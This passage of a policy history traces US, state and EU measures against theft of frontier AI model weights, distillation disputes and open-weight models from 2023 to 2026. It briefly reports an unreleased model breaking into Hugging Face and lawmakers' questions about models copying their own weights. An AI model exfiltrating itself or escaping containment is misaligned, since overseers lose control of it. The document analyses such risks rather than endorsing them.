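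Under the plan, developers would notify an oversight body before a large training run. During development, they would have to follow cybersecurity standards meant to prevent theft or early leaks of the model. They would need a licence before release, and the licence would determine how widely they could share the model. A low-risk model might qualify for an open-weight release, while a riskier one might go only to customers the developer had vetted. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power would have to check and report their customers.

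This design avoided the weakness in Smith's licence to deploy, because the duty to protect the model began before there was a finished model to steal. It also used security standards to address theft and the licence to address publication by a model's owner, which Amodei had put in the same line of his testimony. The four senators did not settle who would write the standards, and offered Congress a choice between a new coordinating body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. They also did not say whether a company had to be able to keep out a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

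The plan names the same four areas of danger Amodei named in July. This is weak evidence of his influence, since governments have long grouped nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together, and adding cyberattacks was common by 2023. Romney also had a more immediate source in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing on 19 September 2023, which had witnesses from RAND, CSET and CSIS. He took part in the questioning, as did Maggie Hassan, who later joined the four senators in turning the plan into a bill.

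They introduced it as the *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* on 19 December 2024. It settled the choice of regulator by proposing an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. With two weeks left in that Congress, the bill had no realistic chance of a vote, and it died when the session ended on 3 January 2025, the day Romney retired from the Senate.

Two broader reports from Congress covered theft much less, and neither required companies to protect their weights. In May 2024, a group of four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy. They called for a way to decide when powerful AI systems should be under export controls, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons designs. Classification would bring much stricter security than Amodei had asked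 for, but the senators proposed only a method for deciding when to use it. The House's bipartisan task force on AI, which reported in December 2024, found little evidence so far for restricting open models and recommended monitoring the risks.

### What an OpenAI employee told the subcommittee

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside AI companies. One of them, William Saunders, had left OpenAI that February after three years as a researcher. He testified that for long periods the company's systems had weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, get around the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

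He did not say that anyone had done so. His evidence was his own experience, he gave no dates, and no outside auditor has published a check of his account. But he was speaking under oath about systems he had used, and his account fits what is known about how companies train models. An outsider would also find this kind of weakness hard to discover.

The risk of theft depends heavily on the number of engineers. In the earlier invented example of fifty engineers, the risk of at least one theft in a year was about 5 per cent. With three hundred engineers and the same odds for each, it is about 26 per cent. Two-party control specifically addresses this problem.

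The day before Saunders testified, OpenAI announced that a board committee would oversee safety and security independently of management. It also said that it was dividing up internal information more strictly and hiring more staff to watch for intrusions around the clock. OpenAI was not replying to Saunders, and it neither confirmed nor denied the weaknesses. Saunders expected the company to say that it was improving, but he doubted that it would be ready in time. He thought every company in the race had the same incentive to put speed first.

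If Saunders was right, voluntary promises had not been enough. In July 2023, while he still worked at OpenAI, the company signed the White House commitments, which included safeguards against insider threats. Commerce sent out its survey in January 2024, a month before he left. It is not public whether OpenAI received the survey or, if it did, what it wrote about GPT-4. Neither measure would have required the company to close the gap.

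### The export rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration treated model weights as something that can be exported, as Amodei had implied by putting "export" in quotation marks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* tightened the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) dates the rule to 13 January. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, said the rule was meant to control the worldwide spread of advanced AI by requiring licences for the chips and for the weights of the most advanced models.

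The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the exceptions, which did much to decide whom the rule would affect. A company that wanted to send a model's weights abroad would have had to work through roughly these steps:

1. Did training take more than 10²⁶ operations? If not, the control did not apply.
2. Had the developer published the weights for anyone to download? If so, the control did not apply.
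3. Was the model less powerful than the best open-weight model? If so, the control did not apply, even above 10²⁶ operations.
4. Did the company have its headquarters in the United States or in one of certain allied countries? If so, it could usually export the weights without applying for a licence, but not to a country under an arms embargo.
5. Would anyone store the weights of one of the most advanced American models outside the United States? If so, they had to meet strict security conditions.

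The exception for weaker closed models was sensible, since a foreign customer could download a better model for free. It also meant that the control would cover fewer models as open-weight models improved. A rival country could deliberately narrow the control by publishing a stronger open-weight model of its own.

Only the security conditions dealt with theft directly. They were the first binding federal standard for storing the weights of commercial AI models, and the government wrote them instead of leaving that to the companies. They were much closer to what Amodei had requested than the reporting duty was. But they applied only abroad, so a company that kept its model in Virginia had no new duty to protect it, although a hacker in Beijing can reach a server in Virginia over the internet about as easily as a server in Japan. If the weaknesses Saunders described were in OpenAI's American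 systems, the rule would not have required the company to fix them.

This is probably because export law gives the government power over goods and information that leave the country. Commerce would have needed another law to regulate storage within the United States, and Congress had not passed one.

Smith's proposal from September 2023 resembles the rule at least as much as Amodei's does. He had suggested one regime for chips, cloud computing and models, with secure data centres as the condition for sending chips to countries in the middle. The rule updated an existing authorisation for trusted data centres and set conditions for storing models there. Yet Smith campaigned against it in early 2025 because it limited how many chips companies could send to countries he considered friends. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) calls the rule the product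 of "a broad interagency process", so it is hard to credit the rule to any one witness or hearing.

### Which links each measure reached

The measures covered Amodei's three links unevenly:

| Measure | Chip-making equipment | Chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Export controls | Export controls | Export controls, but no security standard |
| Executive order, October 2023, and Commerce's proposal, September 2024 | Outside the reporting duty | Reports on large clusters | Reports on who holds the weights and how they protect them |
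| Romney's plan, April 2024 | Not covered | Reports by sellers and renters of computing power | Security standards during development; a licence before release |
| Export rule, January 2025 | Not the subject of this rule | Licences | Licences for some exports; security conditions abroad |

The gaps in the equipment column matter little, because the United States already had separate controls on equipment. Trained models were the part of the AI supply chain with no federal protection in July 2023, and every measure in the table tried to address this. In that sense, officials and senators had moved towards Amodei's position within a year and a half, whether or not his testimony influenced them. Only Romney's plan and the export rule would have required companies to meet a standard. Romney's plan never reached a vote, and Commerce abandoned the export rule just before companies had to comply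 with it.

### The withdrawal

The rule formally took effect at once, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it. They had a year to comply with three of its paragraphs on security. On 13 May, two days before the first compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the bureau said that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", imposed new requirements on companies and damaged relations with other countries. It promised a replacement. These complaints apply much more to the limits on chips, which had angered Nvidia and several allied governments, than to the control on weights, which let most American companies export to most of the world without a licence. Anthropic had publicly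 supported the rule two weeks earlier and had asked for some of the limits on chips to be stricter. The weights control had few vocal opponents, but it was rescinded with the rest of the rule.

The bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it. GAO reviewed the announcement under the law that lets Congress overturn agency rules, and the Senate printed GAO's decision in its record of 18 May 2026 (Congress.wiki, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury wrote about the decision and said the bureau might soon formally rescind the rule. It also warned that the government has five years to bring a case. A company that relied on the bureau's press release and sent controlled weights abroad in June 2025 without the licence the rule still required could therefore in principle face a penalty until June 2030.

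## Congress, the states and Europe on model theft, 2025 to 2026

A House subcommittee held a hearing on trade secrets and "the Global AI Arms Race" six days before the Commerce Department announced it was dropping its export rule for model weights. In 2023 Amodei had talked mostly about people who might carry out biological attacks and had mentioned "some state actor" only in passing. From 2025, members of Congress who worried about AI theft usually had the Chinese government in mind.

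Lawmakers did more about model theft in 2025 and 2026 than the subcommittee had done in 2023. Two senators asked nine companies how they protected their model weights, and in December 2025 Congress put two provisions on AI security into the annual defence law. California, New York and the European Union wrote their own rules. Neither the two provisions nor the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 mentions the July 2023 hearing. The witnesses from Anthropic and CSET who testified on model theft in 2025 and 2026 didn't mention it either.

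### Hearings on trade secrets and China

At the House hearing on 7 May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS began with distillation. OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of collecting its models' answers to train R1, a cheap and capable rival. In *Protecting Our Edge*, Jensen (2025) explained why American law handles this badly. Distillation doesn't copy any code, and American copyright generally protects only work by human authors, so a chatbot's answers may belong to nobody. OpenAI could still complain that DeepSeek had broken its terms of service, but such a complaint is a weak threat against a company in China.

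Jensen's clearest example of theft involved chipmaking machines, the first link in Amodei's supply chain. A former engineer at ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, founded a Silicon Valley company called Xtal, and people linked to Xtal took more than two million lines of ASML's code. ASML sued and won over $800 million. But a related company in China later received official backing, according to Jensen, and ASML was reduced to asking its customers not to buy from it. An AI company that won a lawsuit over stolen weights would be in much the same position.

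Jensen thought export restrictions were futile because Chinese firms get around them through intermediaries and subsidiaries. He wanted the government to treat AI companies as critical infrastructure, as Anthropic had suggested on the day of the 2023 hearing, and to take offensive action against systematic theft.

Anthropic's requests to Congress had meanwhile moved away from storage. On 25 June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark appeared before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In an addendum to his statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". He did not say which weights, though he may have meant something like the control that Commerce had abandoned six weeks earlier. He did not repeat Amodei's request that the law require companies to meet stringent cybersecurity standards.

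Clark gave the committee test results that help show what a thief would have gained at the time. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored about 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. R1 refused only 4 of 24 worrying expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. In mid-2025, then, an attacker could download a free model that seldom refused but scored lower, or steal a better one and train away its refusals. Anthropic ran these tests itself. R1 also beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one of the tests, so Claude's lead was probably less consistent than the totals suggest.

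By December, Anthropic was hardly talking about model weights. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that if senators remembered one thing, it should be the importance of chips and the tools to make them. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Chhabra recommended stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips and frontier models, and voluntary standards for trusted AI shared with allies. He complained that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to "freeload" on American work, but he did not ask for any rule on how companies store their models. He also warned senators against giving the Chinese Communist Party "breathing room", the phrase Amodei had used in 2023 for what he wanted America to have.

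The most likely reason is that the dispute over chips was urgent. That same month, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Self-interest could also explain it, since a security standard would cost Anthropic money, whereas the cost of chip limits fell on Nvidia. But Anthropic had already paid for many such security controls, and a standard might have hurt its rivals more.

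### What thieves have taken

The most useful account of AI theft that Congress heard in these two years came from Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, who had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. On 22 April 2026 she testified to the full Senate Judiciary Committee, the parent of the subcommittee that had heard Amodei. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divided what a thief might want into the models themselves and three things that go into making them:

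- Algorithmic secrets, such as the design of a model or the recipe for training it. These may be only a sentence long, and researchers carry them in their heads when they change jobs. In 2023 an intruder took some from OpenAI's internal messages.
- Training data. Hackers had seized four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier to leading American laboratories, two weeks before the hearing.
- Hardware, especially chip designs. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

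Toner called the models the companies' "crown jewels" but gave no example of anyone stealing one. Such a theft may have happened without becoming known. Nearly three years after Amodei said that models "in theory, could be stolen", the known thefts were still of things related to the models rather than the models themselves.

She thought the weights of a leading model probably took up several terabytes, which would make them awkward but not impossible to steal. At one gigabit per second, three terabytes take a little under seven hours to transfer, compared with under twenty minutes for the largest LLaMA model of 2023. The extra hours give a company more time to notice the theft. If the company also limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take four weeks.

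Toner said distillation can provide training data and let a developer skip some work, but cannot be used to steal an entire model. She found it unclear how much distillation had helped Chinese companies, doubted that it was the main reason they kept up, and warned senators against assuming that all Chinese progress came from theft. She worried that a law aimed only at distillation would draw money and attention away from stopping hackers and disloyal employees.

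Her advice on security was milder than Amodei's in 2023. She asked Congress to "push" frontier companies to do better, but not to pass a standard. She also wanted the Justice Department to assure companies that they could cooperate against thieves without breaking antitrust law, because their lawyers were telling them to limit what they shared. State employment laws might also be discouraging companies from vetting and monitoring their staff closely enough. The changes are modest, but nobody at the 2023 hearing mentioned the obstacles they address.

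### Nine letters about insiders

A week after Toner testified, the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, both Republicans, wrote to nine AI companies. One letter went to Amodei. The senators asked each company whether it believed it could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese attackers, and what it would need if it could not. Nobody asked Amodei this in 2023. The senators also asked how many people had privileged access to the weights, how that number had changed, and whether the company would tell the government if it suspected a theft. The full list is in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

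The question of how many people have access matters because a company that cannot answer it has a problem, whatever its policies say. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) noted that the letters focused on insiders as well as hackers. The two senators also asked whom a company would call if a model tried to copy its own weights outside the company, a possibility that Altman wanted companies to test for in 2023.

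The questions about nationality are harder to defend. Grassley and Banks asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many had access to model weights, and which jobs they were barred from. The senators had some reason to ask, since Ding is a Chinese national and they cited a report that the Chinese government pressures people with family or money in China. But a spy service can also recruit an American in debt, and American AI companies rely heavily on Chinese-born researchers. Toner had told Grassley's committee that companies needed "a scalpel", meaning careful checks on individuals, not "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures".

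The companies had until 26 May to answer, and none of them appears to have published its reply. They may have replied in private, which would be sensible for anything that describes weaknesses. Any of them could also have declined to answer, since a letter from two senators is not a subpoena. The last question was what help from Congress would be useful in securing AI, which Amodei had already answered in July 2023.

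Banks followed up in August 2026 with a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about models that companies have trained but not released. Rules that apply at release do not cover these models. In *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asks how difficult it would be for China to take the weights of the most powerful ones. He wrote because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own model was responsible.

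### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

On 29 September 2025, two years after publishing their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before they could sell, release or publish such a model, and those who refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

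The bill is closer to Amodei's second recommendation in 2023 than to his first. It is weaker than what he asked for, because developers would have to submit to the tests but would not have to pass them. Within 360 days, the Energy Department would propose a permanent system of oversight, and Congress would then decide. Licensing, which was at the top of the senators' 2023 framework, would be only an option for the department to consider.

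Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not require developers to protect their models from theft. It does require them to give the Energy Department materials on request, which could include the code, the training data and the weights. This would put copies of the most valuable American models, or at least the means to make them, in one more place from which they could be stolen. The department has long experience of keeping nuclear secrets, and its laboratories may well be safer than some companies' servers, but the bill does not specify how it should store the copies. Amodei could reasonably have objected that the senators had adopted his call for testing in a way that made protecting models from theft, his other request, more urgent.

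The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It will expire if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Hawley had earlier pursued decoupling from China, the other idea he praised in July 2023. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. The bill, which did not become law, would have applied to sellers, as any export ban does.

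### Two provisions in the defence law

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so members often attach proposals to it that would not get a vote on their own. The act that became law on 18 December 2025 included two provisions on stolen AI.

In June 2025 four House members, two from each party, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). As introduced, it would have required the National Security Agency (NSA) to write an "AI Security Playbook" identifying the weak points of AI developers and their data centres and explaining how to defend them against governments and other well-funded thieves. The bill's broad definition of theft included cyberattacks, insiders and the "exploitation of public interfaces", which would cover at least some distillation. The playbook would also have described how the government might build advanced AI itself in a highly secure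 facility, though this part would not have authorised any regulation.

Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, sponsored a Senate version, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. Neither bill had left committee when Congress adopted the idea in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). The agency must now publish guidance on defending AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries". It must also identify the parts of the AI supply chain that would most help an adversary who obtained them. Amodei made nearly the same argument in 2023, though the phrase "AI supply chain" was common by 2025.

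Congress left out some of the House bill's stronger features. The House sponsors had wanted a final report within 270 days, including a public version. The enacted section requires the NSA to write guidance, but it sets no deadline and does not require anyone to follow the guidance. The agency may publish it at classified levels, where a small AI company might not be able to read it. Congress also dropped the plan for a secure government facility.

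The advice could still be useful. The NSA knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks because it watches them and does similar work itself. A company that ignored its guidance and then had a model stolen would also struggle to convince a court that it had been careful.

The other provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), goes considerably further. It orders the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires, and to put the requirements into its contract rules. The framework expressly covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build the system. It must address insider threats and theft, and give priority to the most capable systems. For those systems, the strictest tier must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are the government computers that handle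 military and intelligence work.

This is the first federal law to require a set level of security for the weights of commercial AI models inside the United States. It uses the government's purchasing power, as Anthropic had suggested in July 2023. Lawfare observed that the standards will become requirements in all the relevant contracts.

The rules apply only to what the Pentagon buys, so a laboratory's newest model, still in testing, is not covered until the Pentagon acquires it. Clark told the House that Anthropic already made special "Claude Gov" models for national security work. A company could guard such models very well while giving its commercial models only ordinary security. Some of the protection would probably extend to the commercial models, because the same engineers and much of the same code are involved.

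The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and contractors can use this to argue against any expensive requirement. Congress asked for a progress report within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework. Contractors have no new duties until the Pentagon finishes the framework and amends the contract rules.

### The bills of 2026

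By June 2026, Congress had a package of bills about AI and China. David Feith, who had worked on technology and national security in the Trump White House, discussed six of them in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026). By his description, five concern hardware. They would limit chip exports, align allies' controls on chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips over the internet, make smuggling harder, and keep Chinese tools out of American factories that receive subsidies.

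Only the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is about models, and it deals with distillation. The government would identify foreign actors who extract the abilities of closed American models and share what it knew with the models' owners. Hacking a company to copy a model's weights is already illegal, so the sponsors may have seen no need to mention it. But the title shows that "model theft" had come to mean distillation in Washington. As Feith describes them, none of the six would require an AI company to improve its security.

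Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. It lists "covered incidents" at companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. The list begins with theft of model weights, attempted theft, serious weaknesses that might allow theft, and attempts by a model to take its own weights. This is much more useful than a list limited to successful thefts, because a company usually learns of a weakness or a failed attempt earlier and with more certainty than of a successful theft. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee.

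Congress is most likely to pass any of these measures as part of the next defence act. A House subcommittee's draft for fiscal year 2027, published by the House Armed Services Committee, included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text.

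The Hugging Face break-in drew some members of Congress to the related problem of keeping AI systems inside the environments where companies test them. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add a containment requirement to a major AI bill and hoped for a committee vote in September. Limits on outgoing traffic and strict control of passwords make it harder for a thief to take a model and for the model to leave without help. A containment rule might therefore improve the security of weights even if its sponsor did not have theft in mind.

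### California, New York and the European Union

While Congress focused on China, two states and the European Union passed rules for AI developers in general. The difference between requiring security and requiring a company to describe its security matters most in these rules.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have reasonable protection against theft, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign hackers, before they began training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Bengio and Russell had both publicly supported the bill. It contained more of what Amodei had asked the Senate for than any federal bill has since, although courts would have had to decide much of what "reasonable" meant.

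Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later, the same day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, though they may black out details that would help an attacker. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

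SB 53 is somewhat stronger than pure disclosure, since a company that promises two-party control and doesn't use it has broken the law. But the company chooses what to promise, so the safest legal course is to promise little. The law also requires developers to tell the state about unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, if it results in death or injury. But if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it to improve its own, nobody would be hurt, and the developer would have no duty under that clause to tell California.

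New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with firmer wording. That version would have required developers to adopt a written protocol with reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors. They would also have had to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if it clearly increased the risk of serious harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The signed version keeps the 72-hour deadline and takes effect in January 2027.

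Only the European Union requires developers in general to meet some level of security. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the buildings and machines that house it. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds.

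"Adequate" means little by itself, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains one way to comply. A company that follows the safety and security chapter goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes down which attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include outsiders who do not work for a government, and insiders.
2. It puts protections in place that meet this goal. The code names many of them, such as a register of every place where the weights are stored, encryption, tight limits on access and background checks.
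3. It has outsiders test whether the protections work.
4. If someone takes the weights, it reports the breach to the EU's AI Office within five days.

The code sets a minimum level of security but doesn't fix how much further a company must go. The company has to aim at stopping a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack, and it has some freedom to decide whether to expect an attack. Like the withdrawn American export rule, the code exempts models weaker than one that anyone can download.

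Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirement and show in some other way that they do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet the requirement up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American developer that sells in Europe therefore has a duty under EU law to protect its model weights, even if it stores them in the United States.

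| Measure | Does it cover theft from a company's servers? | Whom does it bind? | Who sets the level of security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | No | Developers, on testing only, if it passes | Nobody |
| Defence law, section 6601 | Yes | The NSA | The NSA, as advice |
| Defence law, section 1513 | Yes, for AI the Pentagon acquires | Pentagon contractors, once the rules exist | The Pentagon |
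| California's SB 53 | Yes | Large frontier developers | Each developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Each developer |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Providers of the most capable models | Each provider, above the code's minimum |

### The complaint about distillation

In 2026, AI companies complained much more about distillation than about break-ins. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published accounts of Chinese firms collecting their models' answers. Anthropic's was the most detailed, according to Toner. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. It has also accused Alibaba, a far larger company, of distilling its models.

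Those figures work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. This makes distillation hard to stop, because the developer has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts belong to one customer. If it is too suspicious, it will lock out legitimate users.

The companies judged for themselves which exchanges counted as distillation, and they compete with the firms they accused. But their complaint now has some official support. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. They also found that American firms were helping to supply training data to Chinese developers, which is presumably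 business rather than theft.

Feith called distillation "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and complained that the White House had published a memo about it in April 2026 and then done nothing. Others find it hard to accept the word "theft" from AI companies, which trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Jensen reminded the House that The New York Times and others had sued OpenAI over this. A developer that thinks it fair to learn from a newspaper's articles needs to explain why a rival may not learn from its chatbot's answers. It can point to its terms of service and to the Chinese firms' use of fake accounts, which is dishonest in a way that reading a newspaper is not. These are good points about the firms' behavior, but they don't settle whether anyone owns the answers.

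For the purposes Amodei described in 2023, distillation is also less dangerous than stealing weights, because the copy is weaker than the original and the owner can close the accounts used for distillation when it finds them. But as with theft, whoever makes the copy decides whether it has safeguards.

The obvious remedy, restricting who may use American models, can also cut off permitted users. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. It restored access gradually after negotiating with the administration. In a letter that August, published by the Office of Senator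 Schiff (2026), senators warned that customers who feared sudden shutdowns might turn to Chinese models. Despite the June order, the government still had no general rule on how a model's owner should guard the model file.

### Open weights after the Chinese models

In 2023 Amodei worried about the larger open models still to come. By July 2025 he sounded less interested in whether a model was open. He called open source a "red herring" on the Big Technology podcast that month, because he cared about how good a rival's model was, whether or not its weights were public. A competitor would see it that way, but for someone worried about bioterrorists, it still matters a great deal whether the owner can withdraw a model.

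By July 2026, when Amodei made another statement on open-weight models, the larger ones had been released and the best of them were Chinese. This undermined the mandatory testing he had proposed to senators in 2023, which could stop Meta but not a company in Beijing from publishing a dangerous model.

The two House committees reported how extensive this had become. In September 2026, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards. For this kind of attack, stealing Mythos Preview in the spring would have given a thief a lead of about five months over people who waited.

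The committees found that American companies were adopting the Chinese models because they were cheap, good and easy to adapt, and that no American open-weight model matched them at the price. They did not conclude that open weights were a mistake, and their first recommendation was to build an American alternative.

Software companies want Congress to go no further than that. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members have an interest in cheap models, but so do hospitals and small firms. The critics' case against a ban on American releases is also stronger than it was in 2023, because a ban would now deprive people of models they could inspect and run themselves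 while attackers continued to download Zhipu's.

If a future open model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, the public would be no safer if an American company had published it than if a Chinese one had. An American rule would help only if China had a similar one. There are some signs that it might, as the committees noted reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. Under such limits, Chinese developers would need to keep those models on their own servers and would have to start worrying about theft.

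## How the witnesses' predictions and assumptions have fared

In July 2023 Amodei asked the senators to look two to three years ahead. That period ended in July 2026, so his forecast about biological weapons can now be compared with what developers found. Later evidence also bears on the witnesses' assumptions, including how well a company could guard its models and how long a stolen model would give the thief an advantage.

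### The biology forecast

Amodei had warned of a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI models would soon supply every missing step in making a biological weapon. Anthropic acted on that worry in May 2025, two months before the period he had warned about began, by releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The company's policy requires these safeguards once a model can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

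The decision described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) was a precaution and does not prove that the forecast came true. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it had not established that the model had done so. Opus 4 was better than its predecessor at tasks involved in acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. But after releasing the previous model, the company had decided to apply the new safeguards to its next top model whether or not they were needed, partly for practice. The threshold is also lower than the capability in the forecast, because a model can help significantly without filling in every step.

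One of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 compared help from the model with help from the internet alone, a comparison that was missing in 2023. People who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored 63 per cent on average, while people with only the internet scored 25 per cent. The difference is large, but the test assessed written plans and required no laboratory work. OpenAI reached a similar position in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause serious harm.

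Amodei had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the missing pieces were often unwritten laboratory skills. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested such skills by giving 153 novices safe laboratory tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The study used models from mid-2025, and the models available a year later were much stronger.

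In 2026, Amodei still described the biological danger as a future one. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown that AI models could threaten banks and infrastructure through hacking, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". The danger became clear in cybersecurity first. Amodei had named that as an area of risk in 2023, but the study he brought to the Senate was about biology.

Amodei's forecast was therefore right about the direction but probably too early about the date. A firmer judgment is hard because his warning applied only if nobody added safeguards, and companies did add them, so the absence of an attack does not show that he was wrong. The warning has held up reasonably well as a reason to start work on security in 2023, because by May 2025 a leading developer could not say with confidence that its newest model would be safe if stolen.

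### A scale for security

Amodei asked for stringent standards without specifying which attackers a company should be able to stop. In May 2024 RAND filled this gap with *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sets out five security levels. A company reaches a level when it can probably defeat attacks of roughly the size described:

| Level | Attackers the company can stop | Rough size of the attack |
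|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services on ordinary operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The best intelligence services on a top priority | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

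The budgets do not include what the attackers already have. An intelligence service starts with trained staff, a stock of unpublished software flaws and perhaps an agent inside a supplier, so its $10 million operation is much more dangerous than a gang's operation on the same budget. RAND thought reaching the fifth level would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

Amodei's own test was demanding by this scale. He had said on the podcast that stealing from Anthropic should cost more than training one's own model. If training costs $100 million, a company at level 4 fails the test, because it can be confident only of stopping operations that cost up to $10 million. For the frontier models he was discussing, he was asking for security between levels 4 and 5.

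### What Anthropic built

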